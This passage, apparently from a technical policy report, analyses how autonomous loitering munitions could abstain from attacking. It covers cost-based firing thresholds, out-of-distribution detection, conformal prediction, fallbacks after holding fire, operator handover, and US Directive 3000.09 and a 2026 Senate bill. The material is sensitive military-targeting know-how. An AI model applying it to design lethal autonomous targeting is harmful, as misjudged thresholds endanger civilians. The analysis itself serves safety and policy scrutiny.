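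AbstentionBench contains no images, and much more capable models have replaced the ones it tested. Its main lesson for targeting is that improving models' ability to solve problems did not make them better at recognizing problems they couldn't solve. A developer therefore can't infer from a high score on an ordinary benchmark that a model will abstain when it should.

Visual tests have found similar weaknesses. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk et al., 2022) tested models that could skip questions about photographs. The best models were more than 71% accurate when they answered every question. But when they used softmax confidence to decide which questions to skip, they could answer fewer than 8% of them while keeping errors to 1% of their answers. Training a separate component to predict whether an answer was correct raised this share for one model from 6.8% to 16.3%.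 Those models are obsolete, but a munition that could act on only 16% of valid targets would have little military use.

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the harvester case. It removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about images, so that the right response was to reject all the choices. Most of the multimodal models it tested did poorly, including models that did well on the original questions. The overconfidence that Xiao and colleagues reported in 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

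These tests use everyday photographs and diagrams and pose one question at a time. A munition's images may be small, blurred or infrared, and it may have to respond within seconds. Developers who want to use a multimodal model in a munition would have to test it on images from the munition's own camera and measure how often it rejects all the permitted targets when shown a harvester, and how often it does so when shown a real tank.

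## Setting the threshold for holding fire

Detectors and classifiers produce scores, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the munition holds fire. The munition will attack harvesters if the threshold is too loose and ignore tanks if it is too strict. The standard method for setting it starts from how bad each of these mistakes would be.

### Chow's rule for a weapon

Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target, C the cost of striking a protected object such as an ambulance, and M the cost of holding fire on a valid target. Correct decisions cost nothing. Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

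(1 − p)C < pM, or equivalently p > C / (C + M)

If striking a protected object is nine times as bad as sparing a valid target, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. A ratio of 99 to 1 gives 0.99, and 999 to 1 gives 0.999. Conversely, a confidence limit of 0.95, like the one in the munition's release rule, implies that striking a protected object is 19 times as bad as sparing a valid target, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately.

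This is a version of Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's 1957 analysis of classifiers with a reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the usual form, in which abstaining carries the same penalty whatever the object turns out to be. The weapon's version differs slightly because holding fire on a harvester carries no penalty. Its threshold follows the general formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which also shows that a decision between two classes depends on only one number derived from the penalties. Here that number is the ratio of C to M, so a commander doesn't have to put an absolute value on a bus or a tank. The rule takes this ratio as an input, and whether law or morality could fix it is a separate question.

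A single threshold is too crude when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose striking a civilian truck is 9 times as bad as missing a tank, and striking an ambulance is 50 times as bad. The munition detects two objects and assigns each a 92% probability of being a tank. If the other 8% is for "truck", attacking has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, which is less than the 0.92 for holding fire. If the other 8% is for "ambulance", the expected loss from attacking is 0.08 × 50 = 4, so the munition should hold fire.

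### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule gives the best decision only if p is correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice. A program might report 92% confidence but be right only 25% of the time, roughly like the one in the Air Force test. Its reported confidence would pass the 0.9 threshold, although three-quarters of its attacks would be mistakes. If a mistaken attack has a cost of 9 and mistakenly holding fire has a cost of 1, the expected cost of attacking is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, compared with 0.25 for holding fire.

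The classifier's probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But a very high threshold requires fine distinctions. At 0.999, the classifier has to separate images it gets wrong once in 500 times from those it gets wrong once in 2,000.

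*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and that class-specific thresholds do better. The munition could have a stricter threshold for "troop carrier" than for "tank", because ambulances share the troop carrier's hull.

Probabilities also become wrong when the mix of objects changes. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of targets and other vehicles gives a 95% probability that an object is a target, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only one object in six is a target where the munition is flying, the odds before the classifier examines the object are 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds are then 19 to 5, or a probability of 79%, which is below the 0.9 threshold. Elkan gives a general formula for this correction. The formula is valid only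 if each kind of object looks the same as it did in training, so it would not fix the probabilities for vehicles covered in snow.

### Armored vehicles and school buses

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering munition that targets enemy armored vehicles. In tests, it recognizes 99% of them but also mistakes 10% of school buses for armored vehicles.

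The share of the weapon's strikes that hit buses depends on how many buses there are, as well as on these two rates. Suppose the search area contains 20 armored vehicles and 100 buses, and enough munitions fly over it to check each of them once. On average, the munitions strike 19.8 armored vehicles and 10 buses, so about a third of the strikes hit buses. The share would be 2.5% with only 5 buses and 83% with 1,000.

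Now suppose developers add an OOD detector that stops 80% of the mistaken strikes and 15% of the valid ones. In a new region it still stops 15% of the valid strikes but only 30% of the mistaken ones. These figures are invented, but 30% isn't unusually pessimistic, since the best detector for EVA02-L flagged only 35% of the lookalike images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. In the last column of the table, striking a bus counts as 9 and missing a vehicle counts as 1.

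| Weapon | Vehicles struck | Buses struck | Share of strikes that hit buses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19.8 | 10 | 34% | 90.2 |
| Detector in familiar conditions | 16.8 | 2 | 11% | 21.2 |
| Detector under shift | 16.8 | 7 | 29% | 66.2 |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

The detector greatly improves results in familiar conditions, but under distribution shift most of that benefit disappears, and the weapon still loses 15% of its valid strikes. With errors weighted this way, the weapon does slightly worse than one that never fires, even when the detector works. Chow's rule leads to the same conclusion, because 89% of the remaining strikes are valid, just below the 90% threshold.

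Trumbull's own remedies limit where and when the weapon operates. Commanders could use it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, which would lower C, the harm from a mistaken strike. They could also program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked, so that it encounters fewer buses. If this buffer excluded 95 of the 100 buses, only 2.5% of strikes would hit buses. That is a lower rate than the working detector achieves, and the weapon would not need to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

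These measures are sensible but have weaknesses. The buffer works only if the map of schools is complete and up to date. Using the weapon at night can cause distribution shift. If the weapon was tested in daylight, its error rate on buses may be much higher than 10% after dark.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs on which a system acts rather than abstains. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. In the bus example without a detector, the weapon strikes 29.8 of 120 objects, so its coverage is 25% and its selective risk is 34%. Low coverage isn't necessarily bad for a weapon, because most of the objects in its view may not be targets. The share of valid targets it attacks is more informative, and adding the detector reduces that share from 99% to 84%.

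A risk-coverage curve shows how the two quantities change together. An engineer sorts test images from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The invented summer and snow images from the calibration example give three points on each curve:

| Confidence limit | Summer coverage | Summer selective risk | Snow coverage | Snow selective risk |
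|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 10.6% | 100% | 49.0% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 5.8% | 70% | 44.3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2.0% | 40% | 40.0% |

In summer, the engineer can reduce selective risk from 10.6% to 2% by abstaining on half the images. In snow, abstaining on 60% of images only reduces it from 49% to 40%, because confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones as well.

The curve also lets a designer choose a threshold without comparing the value of a tank with the value of a life. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives to Chow's costs. The designer can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. They prove that, when the true probabilities are known, all three approaches give the same kind of rule, which accepts inputs whose expected cost of error is below a threshold. Somebody still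 has to make a value judgment when choosing the maximum risk.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with an ideal one, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The summer classifier is right on 89.4% of images, so an ideal ranking would have no errors until coverage passed 89.4%. Its actual selective risk at 80% coverage is 5.8%.

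Recalibration does little to close this gap because it changes the confidence values but mostly leaves the images in the same order. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely affected the gap, while deep ensembles, which can reorder the images, reduced it most. The gap widened as they corrupted images more heavily, and when they used medical images from a hospital outside the training set. Calibration still matters for a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 based on the consequences of each decision, because the munition compares the confidence value itself with that threshold. Rabanser and Papernot count all errors equally, so their analysis doesn't cover a case in which striking an ambulance is worse than missing a tank.

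A threshold may look safe on a small test by chance. If a classifier makes 8 errors on 400 accepted images, its observed selective risk is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs a wider margin.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied such a margin to 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 labelled images, the best rule for keeping selective risk below 5% accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.05% of those. With 250 images, no threshold on distance in feature space could be certified at that level, although thresholds on simpler scores based on the classifier's probabilities could. The guarantee applies only to new images drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. The experiment used one network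 and no shifted images.

### Combining confidence with unfamiliarity

Chow's rule deals with doubt among known classes, but the munition also needs a limit for unfamiliarity. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best way to combine the two. Let r be how much more likely an image is among unfamiliar objects than among familiar ones. With one choice of costs, the system should abstain when

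0.9 × (1 − confidence) + 0.05 × r > 0.05

For an image that could not come from an unfamiliar object, r is 0 and the confidence limit is about 0.944. If r is 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.972. If r is above 1, the system abstains no matter how confident the classifier is.

The munition's release rule applies two separate limits, so it accepts an object that only just passes both. The combined rule considers both kinds of doubt together, so a moderate amount of each can be enough to hold fire.

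Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that a fixed limit on softmax confidence can produce "arbitrarily bad" decisions when some classes are missing from training, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Their rule depends on r, which nobody knows for objects on which no data has been collected. In practice, developers have to replace r with an OOD score, which brings back all the weaknesses of OOD detectors.

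### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The most common version, which Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out, has three steps:

1. The engineer runs n labelled calibration images, which the classifier did not train on, through it and gives each a score for how badly the correct label fits. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
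2. For an allowed error rate α, the engineer multiplies 1 − α by n + 1, rounds up to a whole number k, and uses the k-th smallest score as the limit.
3. For a new image, the system scores every label and keeps those at or below the limit.

With 99 calibration images and an α of 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A clear picture of a tank might produce the set {tank}, while the armored ambulance built on a troop carrier's hull would produce {ambulance, troop carrier}. The munition could attack only when the set is not empty and every label in it is a permitted target.

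The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image's score for its correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or overconfident, although a poor classifier tends to produce large sets.

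The guarantee limits the average error rate across all images, but the rate can be higher among the images on which the munition fires. Suppose the set omits the correct label for 100 of 1,000 vehicles, as an α of 0.1 permits, and the munition attacks 400 of the vehicles. If all 100 errors are among those 400, a quarter of the attacks are mistakes.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a more suitable extension called conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss. The designer could count each strike on a protected object as 1 and every other outcome as 0, then choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below 0.01. That would allow at most one mistaken strike per 100 objects encountered, on average, but this guarantee still requires exchangeability.

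The average can also hide failures on rare classes. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested conformal methods on a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. The prediction sets included the correct species about 90% of the time overall, as intended, but the rate was below 90% for 43–74% of the species, depending on the method and network. The correct label for a rare type of ambulance could likewise be missing from the sets more often than the average suggests.

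### When exchangeability fails

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Kasa and Taylor calibrated their methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target and tested them on several shifted collections. All the networks missed the target, even on a new set of photographs whose creators had tried to reproduce the original collection process.

The size of the failure is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply chain classification tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the correct answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but could not distinguish the harmless shifts from those that caused large drops. Lee's data were business records, but Rainey and colleagues found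 a similar problem with radar images.

Researchers have proposed several repairs, and each needs information that a munition may not have:

- *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. The engineer has to know or estimate how much more common each kind of image has become. If snow never appeared in the calibration images, no weighting can supply it.
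- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled images from the new setting and assume a limit on how far conditions have changed. Their method reduces the failures but produces larger sets.
- Zhou and colleagues use a small labelled sample from the new setting to train a second model that predicts where the classifier will fail. The conformal guarantee then applies to the new setting, because the calibration images come from there.
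- Adaptive methods adjust the limit as correct answers arrive. Lee found that one of them restored the intended rate under severe shift, but its sets became much less informative.

Zhou's method is the most practical for a weapon if reconnaissance aircraft can photograph the area first and analysts have time to label the images. Adaptive methods are poorly suited to weapons because people may not confirm what a munition hit until long afterwards, if ever.

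According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift requires either assumptions about the shift or a system that is allowed to abstain on some inputs. Abstention can therefore preserve a guarantee when assumptions fail, but the system may have to abstain very often.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi et al., 2025) tests a system with one threshold for its conformal sets and another for abstention. As simulated rain, fog, snow and blur became more severe, the abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. The system should abstain more in worse conditions, but it then made predictions for far fewer inputs. The sets contained the correct label more than 90% of the time for camera images. For lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the paper reports only that the rate stayed above 84.5%, although the target was 90%.

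### Learning to defer

A system can also send difficult inputs to a person. With a fixed confidence limit, it does this whenever the classifier's confidence is too low, even if the person would do no better. A method called learning to defer also accounts for the person's abilities. Developers train the system on images with both the correct labels and a human operator's answers, so that it learns where it and the operator each tend to make mistakes. It then defers when the operator's expected loss from errors, plus a penalty for asking, is lower than its own expected loss.

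Suppose a blurred infrared image shows either an ambulance or a troop carrier. The classifier has a 50% chance of being right, and an operator looking at the same image has a 55% chance. Asking the operator achieves little, so the munition should hold fire. Now suppose a harvester is in clear view. The classifier may be 97% confident that it is a tank, but almost any operator would recognize it as a harvester. With a confidence limit of 0.95, the munition would refer the blurred image to the operator and attack the harvester. Under a good deferral rule, it would refer the harvester image to the operator instead.

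The system can learn to defer on harvesters only if its training data includes harvesters, or at least similar cases in which the classifier was wrong and the operator was right. Learning to defer therefore depends on the closed-world assumption as much as the classifier does. It can correct for known differences between human and machine performance, but it cannot replace OOD detection.

Operators also have limited time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) discusses systems that cap the share of inputs they pass on because review is the bottleneck. If an operator can check 10 images an hour and the munitions produce 40 doubtful ones, the operator should review the 10 for which a human answer would most reduce the expected loss, and the munitions should hold fire on the other 30. In a new region, the number of doubtful images may rise sharply when the operator's help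 is most valuable.

### Higher error rates for some groups

Raising the threshold usually reduces the average error rate, but it can increase the error rate for a particular group of inputs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention can widen existing differences in accuracy. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that covers this work, connects the effect to spurious correlations, patterns that happen to accompany a class in the training data but don't define it.

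Suppose most tanks in the training set are on dirt roads and most tractors are in green fields. The classifier may partly rely on the background, so it will often be confident that a tractor on a dirt road is a tank. The following invented figures show what a confidence limit of 0.95 could do:

| Images | Wrong with no limit | Accepted at 0.95 | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tractors on dirt roads | 60 (60%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
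| 900 other vehicles | 45 (5%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| All 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 750 | 52 (6.9%) |

Applying a confidence threshold lowers the overall error rate from 10.5% to 6.9% but raises the rate for tractors on dirt roads from 60% to 90%. The classifier is confident when it gets these tractors wrong, so the threshold mostly removes its correct answers about them.

Errors still fall, from 60 to 45. A stricter limit on the same weapon in the same area cannot cause additional strikes, and discarding a correct "tractor" label does no harm because the munition would not have attacked the tractor anyway. The danger is that a commander sees the better average and uses the weapon more widely, including where tractors often travel on dirt roads.

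Abstention worked well in the 2020 study when the classifier was equally accurate on each group before abstaining. The survey describes a training method that aims for equal accuracy by focusing on the groups with the worst results. But developers have to know which groups to compare. If nobody separates tractors on dirt roads from tractors in fields, the test report will give only the 6.9% figure, without separate results for the two groups.

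## What the weapon does after it holds fire, and how an opponent can respond

A munition that holds fire is still in the air with a live warhead and dwindling fuel. Designers have to choose its fallback, meaning what it does next, before launch, because it may have lost contact with its operator by the time it abstains. A self-driving car can often respond to uncertainty by slowing down and pulling over, but a small aircraft carrying explosives has no equally harmless option.

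The munition can refer the decision to an operator, take another sensor reading, loiter, return, disarm itself or self-destruct. The first three only postpone the decision, so every sequence of fallbacks has to end with a return, a disarmed crash or self-destruction.

A diving munition also reaches a point after which it can no longer hold fire. If it dives at 50 meters per second and needs 100 meters of height to pull out, it must make its last check at least two seconds before impact. If a red cross becomes visible only at 80 meters, the munition can't pull out in time.

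### Asking an operator

An operator can recognize a harvester that the classifier has no label for, but the munition needs a working two-way radio link to get that help. A 100-kilobyte picture takes 16 seconds to arrive over a weak link that carries 50 kilobits per second. If the operator answers after another 10 seconds, a truck moving at 10 meters per second will have travelled 260 meters. The munition must have tracked the same vehicle throughout, or it may apply the operator's approval to a different one.

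Designers also have to decide what the munition does when no operator responds. If it attacks unless an operator objects within ten seconds, jamming the link has the same effect as approving the attack. If it attacks only after an operator approves, jamming makes it hold fire in every doubtful case, which spares the harvester but also real tanks.

In a 2026 policy paper, ARI, a US AI policy advocacy group, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. When an enemy jams the link, a weapon that can act alone continues its mission, while one that depends on an operator may become useless. But ARI also considers the risk of unintended attacks highest in this setting, because nobody can recall the weapon. An army that buys autonomous munitions to get around jamming therefore can't count on an operator as the main fallback.

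### Looking again

A second look takes time and fuel, and it helps only if it adds information. An infrared camera may reveal a warm engine where a daylight camera shows only branches. But the munition has to carry both cameras, and its developers need training images from both. Looking from a new angle can make identification less accurate if the training images didn't include that angle. The experimental Air Force program that Simpson described did badly on images taken from almost straight above.

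The rule for combining several looks matters as much as the looks themselves. Suppose a tank passes the release rule on 90% of looks and a harvester on 10%. The table below shows how often the munition would attack each under three combining rules.

| Rule for attacking | Tank, independent looks | Harvester, independent looks | Harvester, same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look passes | 90% | 10% | 10% |
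| Any of five looks passes | Over 99.9% | 41% | 10% |
| All of three looks pass | 73% | 0.1% | 10% |

A munition that keeps circling until some image passes has a 41% chance of attacking the harvester. Retrying gradually undoes the protection that abstention provides. Requiring three images in a row to pass is much safer if the images are independent, but they often won't be. If the classifier mistakes a particular harvester for a tank because of its tracks, the tracks will still be there when the munition circles back. The true figure probably lies between the last two columns, and developers can estimate it only by testing on repeated flights over the same objects.

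### Loitering, returning and self-destruction

Loitering makes sense when the cause of the doubt may go away, such as a passing cloud or an intermittent radio link. It doesn't help when the object itself causes the doubt, as with a harvester that will look the same in twenty minutes. Loitering also uses fuel, and people below may see or hear the munition. If somebody shoots it down, it could land in a town.

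Low fuel gives no new evidence about the target, so the harvester is no more likely to be a tank in the last minute of flight than in the first. The munition is worth less by then because it will be lost whether or not it attacks. This slightly changes the consequences of holding fire and may tempt the designer to relax the threshold.

Returning home preserves the munition but takes fuel it could have used to search. A munition that can fly for 60 minutes and takes 15 to reach the search area can search for 45 minutes if it never returns, but only 30 if it keeps enough fuel to get back. A returning munition must also navigate home, possibly with satellite signals jammed, and make its fuse safe before anyone approaches. An enemy who follows it may find the launch crew.

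If the munition can't return, it can disarm its warhead and crash, or detonate somewhere harmless. A disarmed warhead may still contain explosives that a child or an enemy soldier could find. Detonation leaves less behind but needs an empty place. Choosing that place with the camera would require another classifier to tell an empty field from one with people in it, and that classifier could also fail on unfamiliar images. It's simpler to mark a few disposal areas on a map before launch, as long as the map is current and the munition can reach one of them.

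For a munition over a town, a reasonable sequence would be to send the operator one picture, make one more pass if the link is down, and then fly to a marked disposal area while it still has the fuel. The army loses a munition and perhaps a chance to destroy a tank, but the munition hurts nobody in the town unless the fallback fails.

### When holding fire can kill

A warship under missile attack has much less room to hold fire. A missile flying just above the waves may first appear on the ship's radar at a distance of about 27 kilometers. It arrives 90 seconds later at 300 meters per second, or 30 seconds later at 900. The ship can't loiter or come back later, and if its defenses wrongly hold fire, its crew may die.

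Both kinds of mistake have happened in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS *Stark* did not fire at two incoming Iraqi missiles, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. These cases show that "hold fire when in doubt" isn't automatically the safe rule for a ship, but people made both decisions, so the cases are not evidence about how classifiers behave.

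The ship has some advantages over the munition. Airliners don't fly a few meters above the sea, so the ship can identify many threats by their height, speed and direction without recognizing what they look like. An unfamiliar missile flying that low and fast is still a threat, and an OOD flag shouldn't stop the ship from defending itself. The ship can also jam the object's radar or launch chaff, reflective strips that confuse radar, before it is sure what the object is, because neither response would destroy an airliner.

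American policy makes allowances for this kind of defense. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against very fast or very large attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. ARI proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but it also excludes time-critical defenses.

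The argument about saving a crew supports only part of the exemption. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2023 directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is not time-critical. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, adds that the new exemption drops the old requirement that people be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. If a weapon on an uncrewed boat wrongly holds fire, the military loses a boat, which is a much weaker reason for firing in doubt than the loss of a crew.

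### Does Directive 3000.09 require a weapon to detect unfamiliar inputs?

The directive requires testing, training and related measures to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must terminate the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the duration of engagements. Scharre reads the new text as ruling out weapons without limits in time and geography.

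Whether this amounts to a duty to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on what counts as a constraint. Suppose the munition's commander sets four:

- a search area ten kilometers square
- a period of two hours
- visibility above two kilometers
- attacks on enemy tanks only

A satellite-navigation receiver and a clock can check the first two constraints, and a simple sensor can check visibility, but the munition checks the last constraint with its classifier. If the classifier labels a harvester "tank" with 97% confidence, the software registers no breach and doesn't trigger the rule that would end the attack or request help, even though the attack violates the commander's intention.

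The duty is arguably implied. A weapon can't stop at a breach it doesn't detect, so the rule has little value for target types unless something checks the classifier. Other passages in the directive support this reading. The definition of "failure" includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and the department's AI principles call for systems able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences".

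But the directive sets out the result the department wants and leaves the method open. A program could try to reach that result with short missions, small search areas and extensive testing, without ever installing an OOD detector. The standard is also "sufficient confidence", which Scharre describes as softer than "ensure" in the 2012 version.

A separate passage nearly describes distribution shift. Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, the reviewing officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operational environment, use and "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. The weapon itself doesn't have to do the monitoring. A team could satisfy the requirement by examining recordings every month and ordering new tests when the images change, but the munition would still attack the harvester in the meantime. The Deputy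 Secretary of Defense can also waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need, although the waiver doesn't cover the general rule about terminating or asking.

The directive therefore doesn't explicitly require a weapon to detect unfamiliar inputs during an attack. It does put pressure on developers, who would find it hard to justify confidence in a weapon that can't detect unfamiliar objects and has no other protection against attacking them. Commanders could make detection an explicit requirement by adding a constraint, such as attacking only when the OOD score is below a stated limit. The terminate-or-ask rule would then apply when the weapon flags a harvester, just as it does when a munition reaches the edge of its search area.

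The Department of Defense also wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to an acceptable level while the weapon still achieves its mission. It specifies that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A munition that abstained all winter would avoid unintended attacks but would not achieve its mission.

### The Senate's text on autonomous weapons

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved S. 4784, a defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 that includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework would write the directive's review process into law and require that human operators be able to supervise the systems and intervene or terminate their operation. Each system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate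 monitoring data for its controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These requirements mostly concern human control, and none of them directly obliges a weapon to recognize an unfamiliar input. Manual control also depends on communication, so a fail-safe that hands control to a person cannot work when the link to the munition is jammed. Unless the text defines what the weapon does in that case, the requirement could exclude the missions for which militaries most want autonomy. The committee doesn't seem to want that, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

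The proposed records could improve OOD detection more than the rules on control could. The committee's text would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository recorded the confidence and OOD score in each case, engineers could see whether those scores gave any warning before a mistake. No public figures on Maven allow that comparison. Investigators would also have to include cases in which a weapon correctly held fire, because a record of failures alone can't show how often a detector worked.

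The bill had not become law by December 3, 2026. Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*), not over its AI provisions. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a measure to fund the government after December 11. Talks were progressing but still uncertain, including over limits on operations against Iran (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The committee's text on autonomous weapons could still change or be removed before a final vote.

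### Why Ukrainian drones leave the target to an operator

Ukrainian manufacturers have had to deal with jammed links every day, and many now divide the work between pilot and software in a way that avoids some of these fallbacks. A pilot flies the drone by video, chooses a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the link. Because the pilot chooses the target while still connected, the drone doesn't need a human decision after losing the link.

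Manufacturers generally say they leave the decision to a human on purpose, and poor recognition is one practical reason to do so. Ihor Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting finds less than half of the camouflaged targets at the front. If so, a drone searching alone would waste many flights. Recognizing a tank also may not show whose it is, because Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and each has captured vehicles from the other. An operator may know whose tank it is from a map or a radio message.

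A manufacturer's description of its own product is weak evidence of how soldiers use it, and companies have an interest in telling foreign partners that a human remains in control. Still, the practical reasons for keeping a human in control don't depend on good intentions, since a drone that can't tell friend from enemy endangers the army that launches it.

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that engages only the individual target an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. Telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't count as selecting a specific target, because the directive excludes general classes of target.

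A drone needs to be able to abstain even when its target was chosen in advance. Smoke may hide the marked tank, or a second vehicle may pass in front of it, and the tracking software may then follow the wrong object. The software needs a limit on how much the tracked object can change before the drone breaks off. Detecting such a change is easier than recognizing unfamiliar objects in general, because the software compares the current image with one from a few seconds earlier instead of with a whole training set. The drone may already have lost the link to its operator when it breaks off, so the remaining fallbacks are to search for the original target, fly on to somewhere harmless or self-destruct.

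### Operators who receive a flagged case

Most proposals for safe abstention assume that a person can judge the cases the machine can't. ARI argues that this supervision fails in realistic conditions because of short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Two of the best-known examples involve the US Army's Patriot air defense system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both men in the aircraft. Ten days later a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. Patriot's software used fixed rules, and its crews can do little to check a target except consult their own displays and other units. The causes seem to have included time pressure, trust in the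 system, poor communications, and identification equipment that didn't work as intended.

These crews received a definite but wrong classification, while the operator of an abstaining munition receives a flag warning that the classifier's answer is unreliable. That ought to reduce automation bias, though how much may depend on the display. An operator who sees "tank, 97%, unfamiliar" already has an answer to agree with, whereas one who sees only the picture and has to name the object before the classifier's label appears must make an independent judgment. There is little public evidence on this kind of handover, with military images and a few seconds to decide.

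Frequent false alarms can also teach operators to ignore flags. In the earlier example with only 10 unfamiliar objects among 1,000, the weapon would flag about 50 ordinary vehicles and three or four unfamiliar objects, and the operator might stop looking carefully. Analysts in Somalia reacted differently to unreliable output and stopped using Maven's flickering markings. A tired operator could approve flagged attacks by habit, or reject them all, so that the weapon never acts on a doubtful case.

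Workload makes both problems worse. Suppose one operator supervises 20 munitions, each of which examines one object a minute. If the detector flags 5% of objects, the operator gets one picture a minute. If the munitions move to a new region and the detector flags 50%, the operator gets ten pictures a minute and has six seconds for each.

ARI's five-second minimum would give an operator enough time to recognize a harvester that fills the screen, but probably not enough to study a blurred hull, check the map and ask whether friendly troops are nearby. A delay also can't guarantee that the operator uses the time to assess the target. The proposal would do more good alongside the cap on referred cases described earlier.

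Referring flagged objects to an operator can add attacks but can't prevent any, compared with holding fire on all of them. Some of the added attacks will be on real tanks that the detector flagged unnecessarily, which is the benefit of asking. Others will be on harvesters that a hurried operator approved. If the operator approves one in five of the unfamiliar objects, asking adds roughly 0.7 mistaken attacks per 1,000 objects in the earlier example. The operator therefore makes the weapon more useful, but not safer than one that holds fire on every flagged object. Anyone who describes the operator as an added safeguard should say what they are comparing the weapon with.

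### Decoys and disguise

The unfamiliar objects discussed so far arose by chance from weather, terrain and traffic, but an opponent can choose what the munition's sensors detect. The directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (false signals) among the causes of failure and requires weapons to work against opponents who adapt.

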